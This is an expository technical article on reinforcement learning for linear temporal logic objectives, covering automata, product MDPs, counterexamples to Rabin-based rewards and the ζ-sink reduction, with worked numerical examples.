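# Learning policies that maximize the probability of satisfying temporal-logic objectives

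## Temporal logic, automata and the probability of satisfaction

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must eventually happen, never happen or keep happening in an infinite sequence of events. Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977, and it has since become a common way to specify tasks for robots and other controllers. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act, normally to collect as much numerical reward as it can. When the two are combined, a designer writes an LTL formula and the agent looks for the behaviour most likely to satisfy it, without knowing the environment's probabilities.

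A temporal-logic formula lets a designer specify a task without designing rewards. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that carries boxes. With rewards, the designer must decide when to reward the robot, how to weigh a collision against a delivery and how much credit to give for half a journey. Each decision mixes what the robot should do with what will help it learn. The formula "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles" contains only the task. Most learning algorithms maximize reward, however, so the formula still has to be translated into rewards, and it is not obvious that the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

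### Environments, policies and formulas

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state s₀, and a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A labelling function L connects the MDP to logic by giving each state s the set L(s) of facts that hold there, such as "charger" or "trap". Some writers label transitions instead. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, a 2024 paper on average rewards, points out that this lets a formula also mention actions, for instance "reach this state without ever taking that action".

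A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions. A policy chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on the run so far. It is memoryless if it uses only the current state, and it has finite memory if it can summarize the past with a fixed, finite set of memory states. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines the run, so every property that LTL can express has a definite probability.

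LTL builds its formulas from the labels with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four temporal operators. X φ holds at a given step if φ holds at the next one. F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ ("always") if φ holds now and at every later step. The formula φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before that. Most practical objectives combine a few patterns:

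- Safety, G ¬trap: the robot never enters the trap.
- Reachability, F goal: the robot gets to the goal sooner or later.
- Recurrence, GF charger: the robot comes back to the charger again and again, without end.
- Stability, FG home: from some moment on the robot is at home and never leaves.

A robot that shuttles forever between charger and corridor satisfies the recurrence formula GF charger, because it always returns to the charger, but not the stability formula FG charger, which requires it to eventually stay there. The two formulas differ only because runs are infinite. Alur, Bastani and colleagues note in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that in the version of the logic for finite sequences, both formulas hold exactly when the robot is at the charger at the last step.

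The satisfaction probability of a policy π for a formula φ is the probability that a run under π satisfies φ. The learner wants a policy that maximizes this probability. It is also the expected value of a run if each run has value 1 when it satisfies φ and 0 when it does not. This value resembles a reward, but no finite part of a run determines whether GF charger is true, so there is no step at which the agent could receive it. A run that satisfies the formula has value 1 regardless of how soon or how frequently it reaches the charger.

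*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies for a recurring task. The first always makes progress once every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second makes progress at every step; otherwise, it never makes any. If the reward is 1 each time a policy makes progress, the second policy has the higher expected average reward per step (0.5 versus 0.1), although the first is more likely to satisfy the objective (probability 1 versus 0.5).

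### Automata and the single guess

To track a formula step by step, one translates it into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads the run's labels in order. The automaton never finishes reading an infinite run, so acceptance has to depend on what recurs rather than on a final state. Under the Büchi condition, the designer marks some states or transitions as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if it passes through marked ones infinitely often. For GF charger, it is enough to mark the single transition taken at each visit to the charger. The sets of runs that finite automata can recognize this way are the omega-regular objectives, and every LTL formula defines one.

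An automaton is deterministic if each state and label leave exactly one next state. That is convenient, because the automaton can then simply run next to the agent. Unfortunately deterministic Büchi automata cannot express FG a, and the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose one could. Feed it a, a, a and so on. An endless row of a's satisfies the formula, so after finitely many of them the automaton must hit an accepting state. Now insert one step without a and resume the a's. If only a's followed, the formula would still hold, so an accepting state must turn up again. Insert another gap, wait for the next accepting state, and continue forever. The resulting sequence has infinitely many gaps and violates FG a, yet the automaton has passed accepting states infinitely often. (Determinism enters the argument because the path through the early part of the input cannot change with what comes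 later.)

One remedy is a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin condition consists of pairs of sets, one good and one bad, and the automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) gives a three-state automaton for GF b ∨ FG d. Any label with b leads to state q₁, a label with d alone leads to q₂, and a label with neither leads to q₀. The first pair requires visiting q₁ infinitely often and has an empty bad set. The second requires visiting q₂ infinitely often and q₀ only finitely often. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every omega-regular objective, but the requirement to visit a set only finitely often is awkward to translate into rewards.

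The other remedy keeps the Büchi condition and gives up some determinism. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton may offer several next states for the same label, and it accepts if some sequence of choices succeeds. These automata can express every omega-regular objective, but the successful choices may depend on the future, which an agent cannot see. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) restricts the choices by dividing its states into two parts. The initial part contains no accepting states and is deterministic except for jumps into the accepting part. The accepting part is deterministic, and a run that enters it cannot leave.

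For FG a, a jump amounts to the claim that a holds at every step from now on. The accepting part checks this claim and enters a dead state at the first step without a. If the run satisfies FG a, the automaton can jump at any time after the last step without a and still accept. If it jumps earlier, it ends up in the dead state. *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, translates general formulas so that the jump selects which "always" parts of the formula will eventually hold for good, and the deterministic part then verifies that selection.

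Limit-deterministic Büchi automata were used in verification before they were used in learning. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, building on work by Vardi from the 1980s, introduced them to decide whether a random system satisfies a formula with probability 1. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, a 2017 paper, describes them as being as expressive as nondeterministic automata but still deterministic enough for probabilistic analysis.

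### The product, and who makes the guess

To satisfy a formula, an agent must track both its position in the environment and its progress toward satisfying the formula. The product MDP combines the two in a single state. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) constructs it from an LDBA as follows.

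1. The states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. The start is (s₀, q₀).
2. When the agent takes an ordinary action a, the environment moves to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). The automaton reads the label L(s) and moves to the next state that its transition table prescribes.
3. For every jump from q to some q′ the agent gets an extra action. Taking it leads from (s, q) to (s, q′) with probability 1. The environment stands still.
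4. A pair (s, q) is accepting if q is accepting.

A learner can do all of this without knowing P. It observes the label, looks up the automaton's next state and records the pair. The number of pairs is at most the number of environment states times the number of automaton states.

Step 3 lets the agent make the automaton's guesses, which is valid only for some automata. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, compare the best probability that a run of the environment satisfies the objective with the best probability that a run of the product meets the acceptance condition. The product's probability can't exceed the environment's, since the automaton accepts only runs that satisfy the objective, but it can be lower. They show a Büchi automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's but has to guess each symbol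 before reading it. If a fair coin chooses the symbols, the probability of satisfaction is 1, since every sequence satisfies the objective, but the product's probability is 0, since the agent would have to predict every flip correctly forever.

An automaton is good for MDPs if the two numbers are equal for every finite MDP. This property depends only on the automaton, so one can prove it without knowing anything about the environment, as learning requires. Deterministic automata have it trivially, and LDBAs have it under mild conditions that the usual translations meet.

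Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) report in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* that translating a formula into a good-for-MDPs automaton takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length. In the worst case this is no better than building a deterministic automaton, but they report a very large gain in practice. For formulas GF φ in which a finite stretch of the run is enough to establish φ, they found a direct construction that is only singly exponential.

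The number of wrong choices an automaton offers matters as well as its size. A program given the whole product can find the right jump by working backwards from the accepting part, but a learner works forwards and has to discover that jump among all the wrong ones. Hahn and colleagues therefore built "slim" automata with at most two successors per label, and their 2019 experiments suggest that learning goes better when an automaton offers fewer wrong choices and lets the agent recover from some of them.

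### Where runs end up

An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in each, such that these actions never lead outside the set and the agent can get from any state in it to any other using only them. Inside an end component, the agent can stay forever and take every one of its actions infinitely often with probability 1, for example by choosing among them at random. Conversely, under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component with probability 1. For example, if an action leads outside a region with probability 0.01, the chance of still being inside after a thousand uses is about 0.00004, and an agent that uses the action forever will leave with probability 1. The agent can therefore keep using that action forever only if it also keeps visiting states outside the region.

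Under a Büchi condition, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state or transition. The maximum probability of satisfying the condition equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. If a run passes accepting states infinitely often, then, except with probability 0, the part of the product it visits infinitely often is an accepting end component. Conversely, an agent that reaches an accepting end component can satisfy the condition with probability 1 by staying there and visiting all of it infinitely often. An agent can still fail after reaching the component if it loops forever through part of it without passing an accepting state.

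The question about infinite behaviour is now one about reaching a target, so a memoryless policy on the product is sufficient. Reaching a target with the highest probability requires no memory, and inside the component the policy only needs to choose, in each state, an action that has some chance of bringing the agent closer to an accepting state. In the environment, this becomes a finite-memory policy whose memory is the automaton's state. For example, suppose a robot starts in a hallway between two rooms and must keep visiting both rooms forever. A memoryless rule that always picks the same door in the hallway fails, but the automaton's state records which room the robot must visit next.

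In a small example with the objective FG a ∨ FG b, a robot stands in a corridor. "Left" leads to a room labeled a with probability 0.9 and to an unlabeled trap with probability 0.1. "Right" leads to the room labeled a or to a room labeled b, each with probability 0.5. The robot stays forever in whichever room or trap it enters. The corridor carries both labels so that no claim fails because of the corridor itself.

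The LDBA that Bozkurt and colleagues use for this formula has four states. It can jump from q₀ to q₁, which stands for "a from now on", or to q₂, which stands for "b from now on". Both q₁ and q₂ are accepting. If the required label fails to hold after the jump, the automaton moves to the dead state q₃. If the robot goes right and ends up in the room with label a, the product state is (room a, q₀). The jump to q₁ then leads to (room a, q₁), which repeats forever and is an accepting end component. The room with label b works the same way with q₂.

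| Move | When the agent jumps | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| right | after seeing the room, to the claim that fits | 1 |
| right | in the corridor, to either claim | 0.5 |
| left | in the corridor or in the room, to "a from now on" | 0.9 |
| either | never | 0 |

The 0.5 is too low, because a robot that goes right satisfies the formula with probability 1 in the environment. The product counts half of those runs as failures because the claim the robot made beforehand was wrong. For any given policy, the product's probability is therefore only a lower bound on the true one, and the two are guaranteed to be equal only at the optimum. Bozkurt and colleagues remark on a similar case and call it harmless, since another policy produces the same runs with the jump in the right place. This is correct for the optimum, but the difference can matter during learning. An agent that usually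 jumps in the corridor will find "left" better than "right", 0.9 against 0.5, and it cannot undo a jump within an episode.

### From known probabilities to learning

If P is known, a model checker, a program that verifies formulas against a model, can compute the maximum probability of satisfaction exactly, along with an optimal policy. It translates the formula into an automaton, builds the product with the MDP, finds the accepting end components by graph search and computes the best probability of reaching them, for instance by linear programming. Once the product is built, the remaining steps take time polynomial in its size. Sickert and Křetínský, in *MoChiBA*, added an LDBA version of the procedure to the model checker PRISM. The formula's length remains the bottleneck in theory. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) states that the problem is complete for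 doubly exponential time on MDPs.

The difficulty comes from learning. Whether a region is closed, and therefore an end component, can hang on one transition of tiny probability that the agent has not yet seen, which is also why guarantees from finite data are available only for formulas that a fixed number of steps settles, unless one assumes more about the environment. What a learner does have is a set of well-tested algorithms for maximizing reward. Let rᵢ be the reward at step i. The discounted reward of a policy is

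E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

and its long-run average reward is

lim inf (1/t) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁] as t goes to infinity.

Rewards may depend on an automaton's state as well as on the environment, and an automaton that gives such rewards is called a reward machine. The long-run average reward does not depend on any finite beginning of the run, whereas discounting puts most of the weight on early rewards.

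Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which discounting can favor the policy less likely to satisfy the objective. The objective is to reach a goal eventually, and each step at the goal gives a reward of 1. The first policy reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise enters a dead end. The second goes to an intermediate state, from which it moves to the goal with probability ε at each step, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. Their formulas give expected discounted returns of γ/(2(1 − γ)) for the first policy and εγ²/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)) for the second. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, these are 4.5 and about 0.74. Even with γ = 0.99, the first policy has the higher return, 49.5 to 49.3. The second has the higher return only when γ exceeds 1/(1 + ε), and ε is unknown during learning.

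The standard algorithm for discounted reward is Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of what action a in state s is worth if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step from s to s′ with reward r it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. On a product MDP, s is the pair of environment state and automaton state. The method is model-free: it never estimates P. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the correct values, and the usual proof relies on γ being less than 1, because each exact update then shrinks the largest error by at least that factor.

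To learn the probability of reaching a target, we would ideally set γ to 1, give no rewards along the way, and fix the table at 1 on the target and 0 in dead ends, but end components can make this fail. In the example, the trap leads only to itself. If its table entries start at 1 and nobody has marked it as a dead end, every update replaces 1 by 1, and "left" looks as good as "right". Bozkurt and colleagues warn of this failure. Even a correct table can lead to a bad policy. In the pair (room a, q₀), jumping and waiting both have value 1, because an agent that waits can still jump later. An agent that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never jumps and succeeds with probability 0. Setting γ below 1 removes the tie by making waiting slightly less valuable, but it introduces the distortion shown in the waiting-room example.

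Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, proved that the undiscounted update converges with probability 1 if no state outside the target and the dead ends belongs to an end component. Their proof uses the expected time until the run terminates in place of a discount. The exact update shrinks errors in a norm with weights based on that time, and the algorithm does not require these weights. Its table has one entry per state and action, while methods that estimate P store one per state, action and next state. On a standard benchmark set, a variant that replays each episode backwards needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best of the methods that estimate P. For other MDPs, Chang and Bansal point to a standard reduction that merges each maximal end component (one not contained in a larger end component) into a single state. However, this reduction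 requires knowing where the end components are, which depends on which transitions are possible.

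## Rewards read off a Rabin automaton, and two examples where they fail

The first attempt to turn general LTL formulas into rewards used deterministic Rabin automata. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) translated the Rabin condition almost literally. For each pair, they assigned a positive reward to the states that a run must visit infinitely often and a penalty to those that it may visit only finitely often.

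They first build the product of the environment and the automaton, which needs no jumps because the automaton is deterministic. For pair i, with good set Gᵢ and bad set Bᵢ, the reward in the product state (s, q) is

- w_G > 0 if q is in Gᵢ,
- w_B < 0 if q is in Bᵢ,
- 0 otherwise.

An automaton with k pairs gives k reward functions on the same product. The learner maximizes each discounted reward separately, which produces k policies. A graph search then checks whether any of these policies satisfies the formula with probability 1.

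Sadigh and colleagues' theorem states that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there are a pair i, a discount factor γ* below 1 and a penalty w_B* such that, for every γ ≥ γ* and every w_B ≤ w_B*, any algorithm that maximizes the discounted reward for pair i finds such a policy. The idea is that with γ close to 1, visiting good states forever outweighs any finite delay, and a large penalty discourages repeated returns to bad states. They conjectured that maximizing suitable rewards would also maximize the satisfaction probability when it cannot reach 1.

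Later authors call this the first model-free approach. The reward is model-free, since computing it requires no transition probabilities, but the algorithm that Sadigh and colleagues ran estimates them by counting transitions. It pools the counts of all product states that share an environment state, because the automaton's state does not affect how the environment moves.

They tested the method on two problems. In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent had to visit regions A and B repeatedly and never enter region C. Each action was meant to move the agent diagonally but left it in place with probability 0.2. With rewards of 500 and −500, γ = 0.98 and 600 trials of 200 steps, the learner found a satisfying policy. The other problem was a network of two traffic signals, with 11,840 product states. A controller computed from an approximate traffic model did not fully satisfy the formula, but after further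 learning on the true dynamics it often did in simulation. Both problems used an automaton with only one Rabin pair, so they did not test the method with several pairs.

### Choosing a pair in advance

Hahn and colleagues disproved the theorem with a grid of four cells. The robot starts in one corner. The other cell in its row is labeled g₀, the other cell in its column is labeled g₁, and the diagonally opposite cell, which is forbidden, is labeled b. The formula is (FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b, so the robot must eventually settle in one of the two goal cells and never enter the forbidden one. The action "rest" keeps the robot where it is, and "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p.

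From the start, "go" always leads to a goal cell, where the robot can rest forever, so the task can be satisfied with probability 1.

The automaton has one pair for each goal. Under the reward for g₀, the robot earns w_G for each step in the g₀ cell and pays the penalty for each step in the start cell or the g₁ cell. Suppose it lands in the g₁ cell. It has already done everything that the formula requires, but if it rests there it pays the penalty forever. If it goes on, it returns to the start with probability 1 − p and enters the forbidden cell with probability p. The reward-maximizing policy takes this risk. Let x be the probability that it eventually reaches the g₀ cell from the start. Then

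x = p + (1 − p)(1 − p)x, so x = 1/(2 − p).

Under the reward for g₁, the robot likewise abandons the g₀ cell, and its probability y of reaching the g₁ cell satisfies

y = (1 − p) + p · p · y, so y = 1/(1 + p).

Both policies succeed with probability 2/3 when p = 1/2, but with probabilities of about 0.91 and 0.53 when p = 0.9. Changing the penalty does not help, because even with no penalty, a robot that rests in the wrong goal cell earns nothing there, while one that moves on still has some chance of reaching the right cell.

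The final check would correctly reject both policies. A user who trusted the theorem would then conclude that no policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, although "go once, then rest" does.

The mistake in Sadigh and colleagues' proof is a proposition, stated without proof, that requires one pair to work wherever the run may end up. But a policy satisfies a Rabin condition with probability 1 if almost every run satisfies at least one pair, and that pair can differ between runs. In the grid, some runs satisfy the pair for g₀ and others the pair for g₁, depending only on chance. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) avoids this problem because the agent can see where it landed before it jumps.

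### Paying for frequency

The reward can fail even when the automaton has only one pair. In the other counterexample, the formula is G ¬b ∧ GF g, which requires the robot to keep returning to cells labeled g and never enter the cell labeled b. From the start cell, which has neither label, action a begins a loop between the start and a g cell. Action b leads with probability p to another g cell, where the robot can stay forever, and with probability 1 − p to the forbidden cell.

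A deterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula. It is equivalent to a Rabin automaton with a single pair whose bad set is empty, so there is no penalty, and the robot earns 1 for each accepting transition. In the loop, every second transition is accepting.

| First action | Satisfaction probability | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| a, then the loop | 1 | 1/2 |
| b, then stay if it worked | p | p |

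For p above 1/2, the policy with the higher average reward takes a risk that isn't needed to satisfy the formula. Hahn and colleagues argue in terms of average reward because, in a finite MDP, a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1 also has the highest average reward. The discounted returns are γ/(1 − γ²) for the loop and pγ/(1 − γ) for the gamble, so the gamble has the higher return when p > 1/(1 + γ). With p = 0.6, a learner with γ = 0.5 prefers the loop, but a learner with a large discount factor, as the theorem requires, can choose the wrong policy. At γ = 0.99 it prefers the gamble, by about 59.4 to 49.7.

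A different choice of automaton can fix this example. An equivalent Rabin automaton could enter a trap state after a visit to the forbidden cell and list that state as bad. The agent would then receive a penalty R at every step after a violation, and the gamble would average p − (1 − p)R. With p = 0.9, any R above 4 makes the loop better. This works because the forbidden cell appears in the formula. Suppose instead that the formula is only GF g and that the gamble fails by leading to an unlabeled dead end. The automaton then has no trap state, and its state is the same whether the robot is stuck in the dead end or between two visits to g. A penalty for every step without g would favor the gamble even more, since it would fall on half of the steps in the loop but, with p = 0.9, on only about a tenth of the steps after the gamble.

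The dead end is a rejecting end component. Bozkurt and colleagues list such components, along with multiple Rabin pairs, as the conditions under which the 2014 method can fail. Sadigh and colleagues overlook rejecting end components in their proof. They compare the reward-maximizing policy with the satisfying policy at a state where the first is stuck, and assume that the second would earn more from there. But no policy earns anything from a dead end, and the satisfying policy succeeds only because it never enters one.

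The two faults have different remedies. Replacing the Rabin automaton with an LDBA lets the agent choose its goal late, but the reward can still favour frequent visits over guaranteed ones. Hahn and colleagues point out that the earliest LDBA-based rewards had this problem. Their solution ends the episode with a small probability at each accepting transition and gives a reward only when this happens, so the agent can collect it at most once.

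### Why a better reward on the same automaton does not exist

Adding the two reward functions together does not work in general either. In the four-cell grid, resting in either goal cell would then earn w_G + w_B per step. If the penalty is larger than the reward, this sum is negative, and the robot does better in the forbidden cell, where it earns 0. If the penalty is smaller, the robot behaves correctly in this grid. But in an environment where it can alternate forever between a g₀ cell and a g₁ cell, doing so earns the same w_G + w_B at every step and violates the formula.

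No other choice of numbers avoids this. Apart from its trap state, the automaton for the two goals has only one state, so a reward based on it can depend on the current label but not on the one before. If resting at g₀ forever is worth A and resting at g₁ forever is worth B, then alternating is worth something between A and B, whether the learner uses average or discounted reward. Now consider an environment that starts with a coin flip. After heads, the robot chooses between alternating and resting at g₀; after tails, between alternating and resting at g₁. After at least one of the two outcomes, alternating is worth at least as much as resting, so some reward-maximizing policy violates the formula.

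Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) give a general theorem of this kind in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*. It covers rewards that depend only on the automaton's own transitions and on a few parameters, such as a discount factor, that may be tuned to the environment. Such a reward is faithful if it ranks policies in the same order as their satisfaction probabilities. In a deterministic automaton, each run has a set of states that it visits infinitely often. By the theorem, a faithful reward can exist only if every union of accepting sets is accepting and every union of rejecting sets is rejecting, whenever some run visits exactly the states in that union infinitely often.

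The proof uses an environment in which the agent picks every label itself. For each accepting set, there is a policy whose runs end up in exactly that set. All these policies satisfy the objective with probability 1, so a faithful reward must treat them all as optimal. A policy that picks at random among their actions at every step would then be optimal too, but its runs visit the whole union of the accepting sets infinitely often. Under a Rabin condition, a union of rejecting sets is always rejecting, but a union of accepting sets may not be accepting. In this example, a run may see only g₀ or only g₁ in the long run, but it may not see both infinitely often.

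The proof applies only to reward criteria under which mixing optimal memoryless policies gives another optimal policy. Discounted reward has this property, but average reward does not, although Hahn and colleagues list it as well. For example, if a robot earns 1 for each step it stays in a room and 0 for each step it changes rooms, settling in either the left or the right room averages 1, while flipping a coin between these two policies at every step averages 0.5. The result for the two-goal automaton still holds, because the comparison of resting with alternating does not rely on mixing. For average reward, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves a separate impossibility result for reward machines that read only labels.

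Hahn and colleagues also explain the result by considering the opposite objective. If a reward were faithful to a Rabin condition, a learner could maximize the negative of that reward to find the policy most likely to violate the condition. For discounted and average reward, the product always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, but violating a Rabin condition can require memory. For example, the formula FG ¬left ∨ FG ¬right is true if the robot eventually stops visiting at least one of two rooms. To violate it, the robot has to keep visiting both rooms, as in the earlier hallway example, so it must remember which one it visited last. A Rabin automaton with a single state can express this formula but does not record the last room. A deterministic memoryless policy on the product therefore always picks the same door, which satisfies the formula instead of violating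 it.

### What extra memory changes

One additional bit is enough for the two-goal formula. The bit stores which goal the robot is currently relying on. Whenever that goal's label is missing, the bit switches to the other goal and the automaton records a miss. The formula FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁ is true exactly when the number of misses is finite. Alternating between the goals now produces infinitely many misses, while resting at either one produces only a few, so a reward based on misses can distinguish the two behaviors. In the four-cell grid with p = 1/2, suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each miss and for each step after entering the forbidden cell. The policy "go once, then rest" has an average reward of 0, and the policy that holds out for g₀ has an average reward of −1/3.

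The bit turns the Rabin condition into a simple case of a parity condition, which gives every automaton state a number and accepts a run if the highest number it visits infinitely often is odd. Under a parity condition, unions of accepting sets are accepting and unions of rejecting sets are rejecting, and faithful rewards are known. These rewards must do more than penalize each miss, because the total penalty again depends on how often misses occur, which matters when no policy can satisfy the objective with probability 1. Every deterministic Rabin automaton has an equivalent parity automaton, but Hahn and colleagues note that the translation can increase the number of states by a factorial factor. In an LDBA, the state after a jump provides the memory by recording which claim the agent has made.

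*Mungojerrie*, a tool for testing rewards for omega-regular objectives, still includes the 2014 reward, with a warning that it may produce incorrect results. The tool accepts Rabin automata only if they have a single pair, because it can convert these to parity automata without adding states.

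## Turning infinite repetition into reaching a sink state

No finite run can settle whether the Büchi condition is met, so Hahn and colleagues, whose counterexamples showed that the Rabin rewards fail, replace it with a condition that a run can meet at a definite moment. They add a sink state to the product and give every accepting transition a small probability of leading there. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and no other reward.

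### The construction

The construction has one parameter, ζ (zeta), a number between 0 and 1.

1. Build the product of the environment and an LDBA for the formula.
2. Add a sink state t that leads only to itself.
3. Redirect each accepting transition to t with probability 1 − ζ, and multiply the probabilities of its original destinations by ζ.
4. Give a reward of 1 on arrival in t.

For example, if an accepting transition originally led to two states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, then with ζ = 0.99 it leads to them with probabilities 0.693 and 0.297, and to the sink with probability 0.01.

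A learner can carry out step 3 without knowing the environment's probabilities. A program runs the automaton alongside the environment. Each time the automaton takes an accepting transition, the program either gives the reward and ends the episode, with probability 1 − ζ, or lets the run continue unchanged.

A run that keeps accepting faces this coin again and again. Its chance of surviving n flips is ζⁿ, which shrinks to 0, so it reaches the sink with probability 1 whether it accepts at every step or once in a thousand steps. A run that accepts k times and then never again escapes the sink with probability ζᵏ. If N is the number of accepting transitions that a run would make in the original product, then

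sink probability = E[1 − ζᴺ], where ζᴺ counts as 0 if N is infinite.

This removes the problem of rewarding frequency. In the earlier example, for every ζ, the safe loop reaches the sink with probability 1 and the gamble reaches it with its success probability p.

### How far the sink probability can be off

Let a be the probability that a policy satisfies the Büchi condition in the product, and let p(ζ) be the probability that it reaches the sink. Every accepting run reaches the sink, so p(ζ) is at least a. It can be higher because a run that would otherwise fail the condition may take some accepting transitions first and enter the sink from one of them.

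Under a memoryless policy, every run eventually settles, with probability 1, in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps visiting. If that set contains no accepting transition, all the run's accepting transitions came before it settled. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before that point, which is finite in a finite MDP. The chance that at least one of k coin flips ends the run is at most k times the chance for a single flip, so 1 − ζᵏ ≤ k(1 − ζ). Averaging over k gives

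a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) f.

As ζ approaches 1, the sink probability therefore approaches the satisfaction probability.

Suppose a path passes 20 accepting transitions and then reaches a dead end. It never satisfies the objective, but its sink probability is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 and 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18 at ζ = 0.99. The bound is 2 at ζ = 0.9, which is useless because probabilities never exceed 1, and 0.2 at ζ = 0.99, which is quite tight.

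Suppose the agent also has an alternative that satisfies the objective with probability 0.5 and passes no accepting transitions when it fails. The alternative's probability of reaching the sink is 0.5 for every ζ. The agent prefers the path that always fails at ζ = 0.9 and the alternative at ζ = 0.99, with the switch at ζ ≈ 0.966.

### The threshold

Hahn and colleagues prove that, for every finite MDP and every objective, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for all larger ζ, a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the sink also maximizes the probability of satisfying the objective.

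The proof relies on the fact that a finite product has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Let a* be the best satisfaction probability among them and δ the gap between a* and the best value below it. Let f_max be the largest f of any of these policies. Choose ζ so that (1 − ζ) f_max < δ. Then a policy with satisfaction probability a below a* has

p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) f_max < a + δ ≤ a*,

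while an optimal policy has a sink probability of at least a*. No suboptimal policy can therefore maximize the sink probability. Because the LDBA is good for MDPs, an optimal policy in the product is also optimal in the environment.

In the example, δ = 0.5 and f_max = 20, so the proof requires ζ above 0.975, which is slightly higher than necessary. If the alternative succeeded with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, the proof would require ζ above 0.995, and 0.99 would in fact be too low, since 0.18 is more than 0.1.

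A learner knows neither δ nor f_max. The number of states does not determine them either, as a single leaky room shows. Suppose every step in the room is an accepting transition, which returns the robot to the room with probability 1 − ε and drops it into a dead end with probability ε. The robot will fall eventually, so the satisfaction probability is 0. The sink probability is

(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ + ζε),

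which is about 0.91 for ε = 0.001 and ζ = 0.99. To rank this room below the alternative that succeeds half the time, ζ has to exceed 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.999. A robot that has spent 300 steps in the room has a 74% chance of never having seen the leak. Chang and Bansal make this objection to the whole approach: the threshold depends on the very probabilities that a model-free learner is trying not to estimate, so nobody can certify a fixed ζ in advance.

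*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses no rewards and handles an unknown p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability, by assuming smaller and smaller lower bounds on it. In stage k, the learner assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ, estimates part of the model from simulations and computes a policy. The error tolerance and failure probability also halve at each stage. With probability 1, only finitely many stages produce a suboptimal policy. The last such stage depends on p_min and on the same kind of gap as δ, so the user cannot tell when it has passed.

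### When success is certain, any ζ will do

No threshold is needed if some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. That policy also reaches the sink with probability 1, so every policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the sink does too. Suppose one of these maximizing policies could still end up in a region with no accepting transitions. Then, with positive probability, a run would follow some finite path there without being sent to the sink at any accepting transition along the way. The probability of reaching the sink would be less than 1, which is a contradiction.

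However, this argument needs exact values. At ζ = 0.5, the failing path with 20 accepting transitions has a sink probability of about 0.999999. A learner that estimates values from samples cannot reliably distinguish this probability from 1.

### Experiments in Mungojerrie

Hahn and colleagues implemented their construction in a tool, *Mungojerrie*, which has since grown to include more than 100 benchmarks and several published rewards for omega-regular objectives. The tool reads a model of the environment and an automaton, but an interpreter gives the learner only the current state, the available actions and the reward, not the transition probabilities. After learning ends, a built-in model checker computes the exact probability that the learned policy satisfies the objective.

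The tool's introductory example is a gambler who starts with 5 units and wants to reach 7. She bets one, two or three units at a time on a fair coin, and she gives up if her wealth falls to one unit for the second time. The learned policy bets two units when she has 5, three when she has 3 and one when she has 6, so she never has exactly one unit. She succeeds with probability 5/7, which is the highest possible because fair bets keep her expected wealth at 5 and she has 7 when she succeeds.

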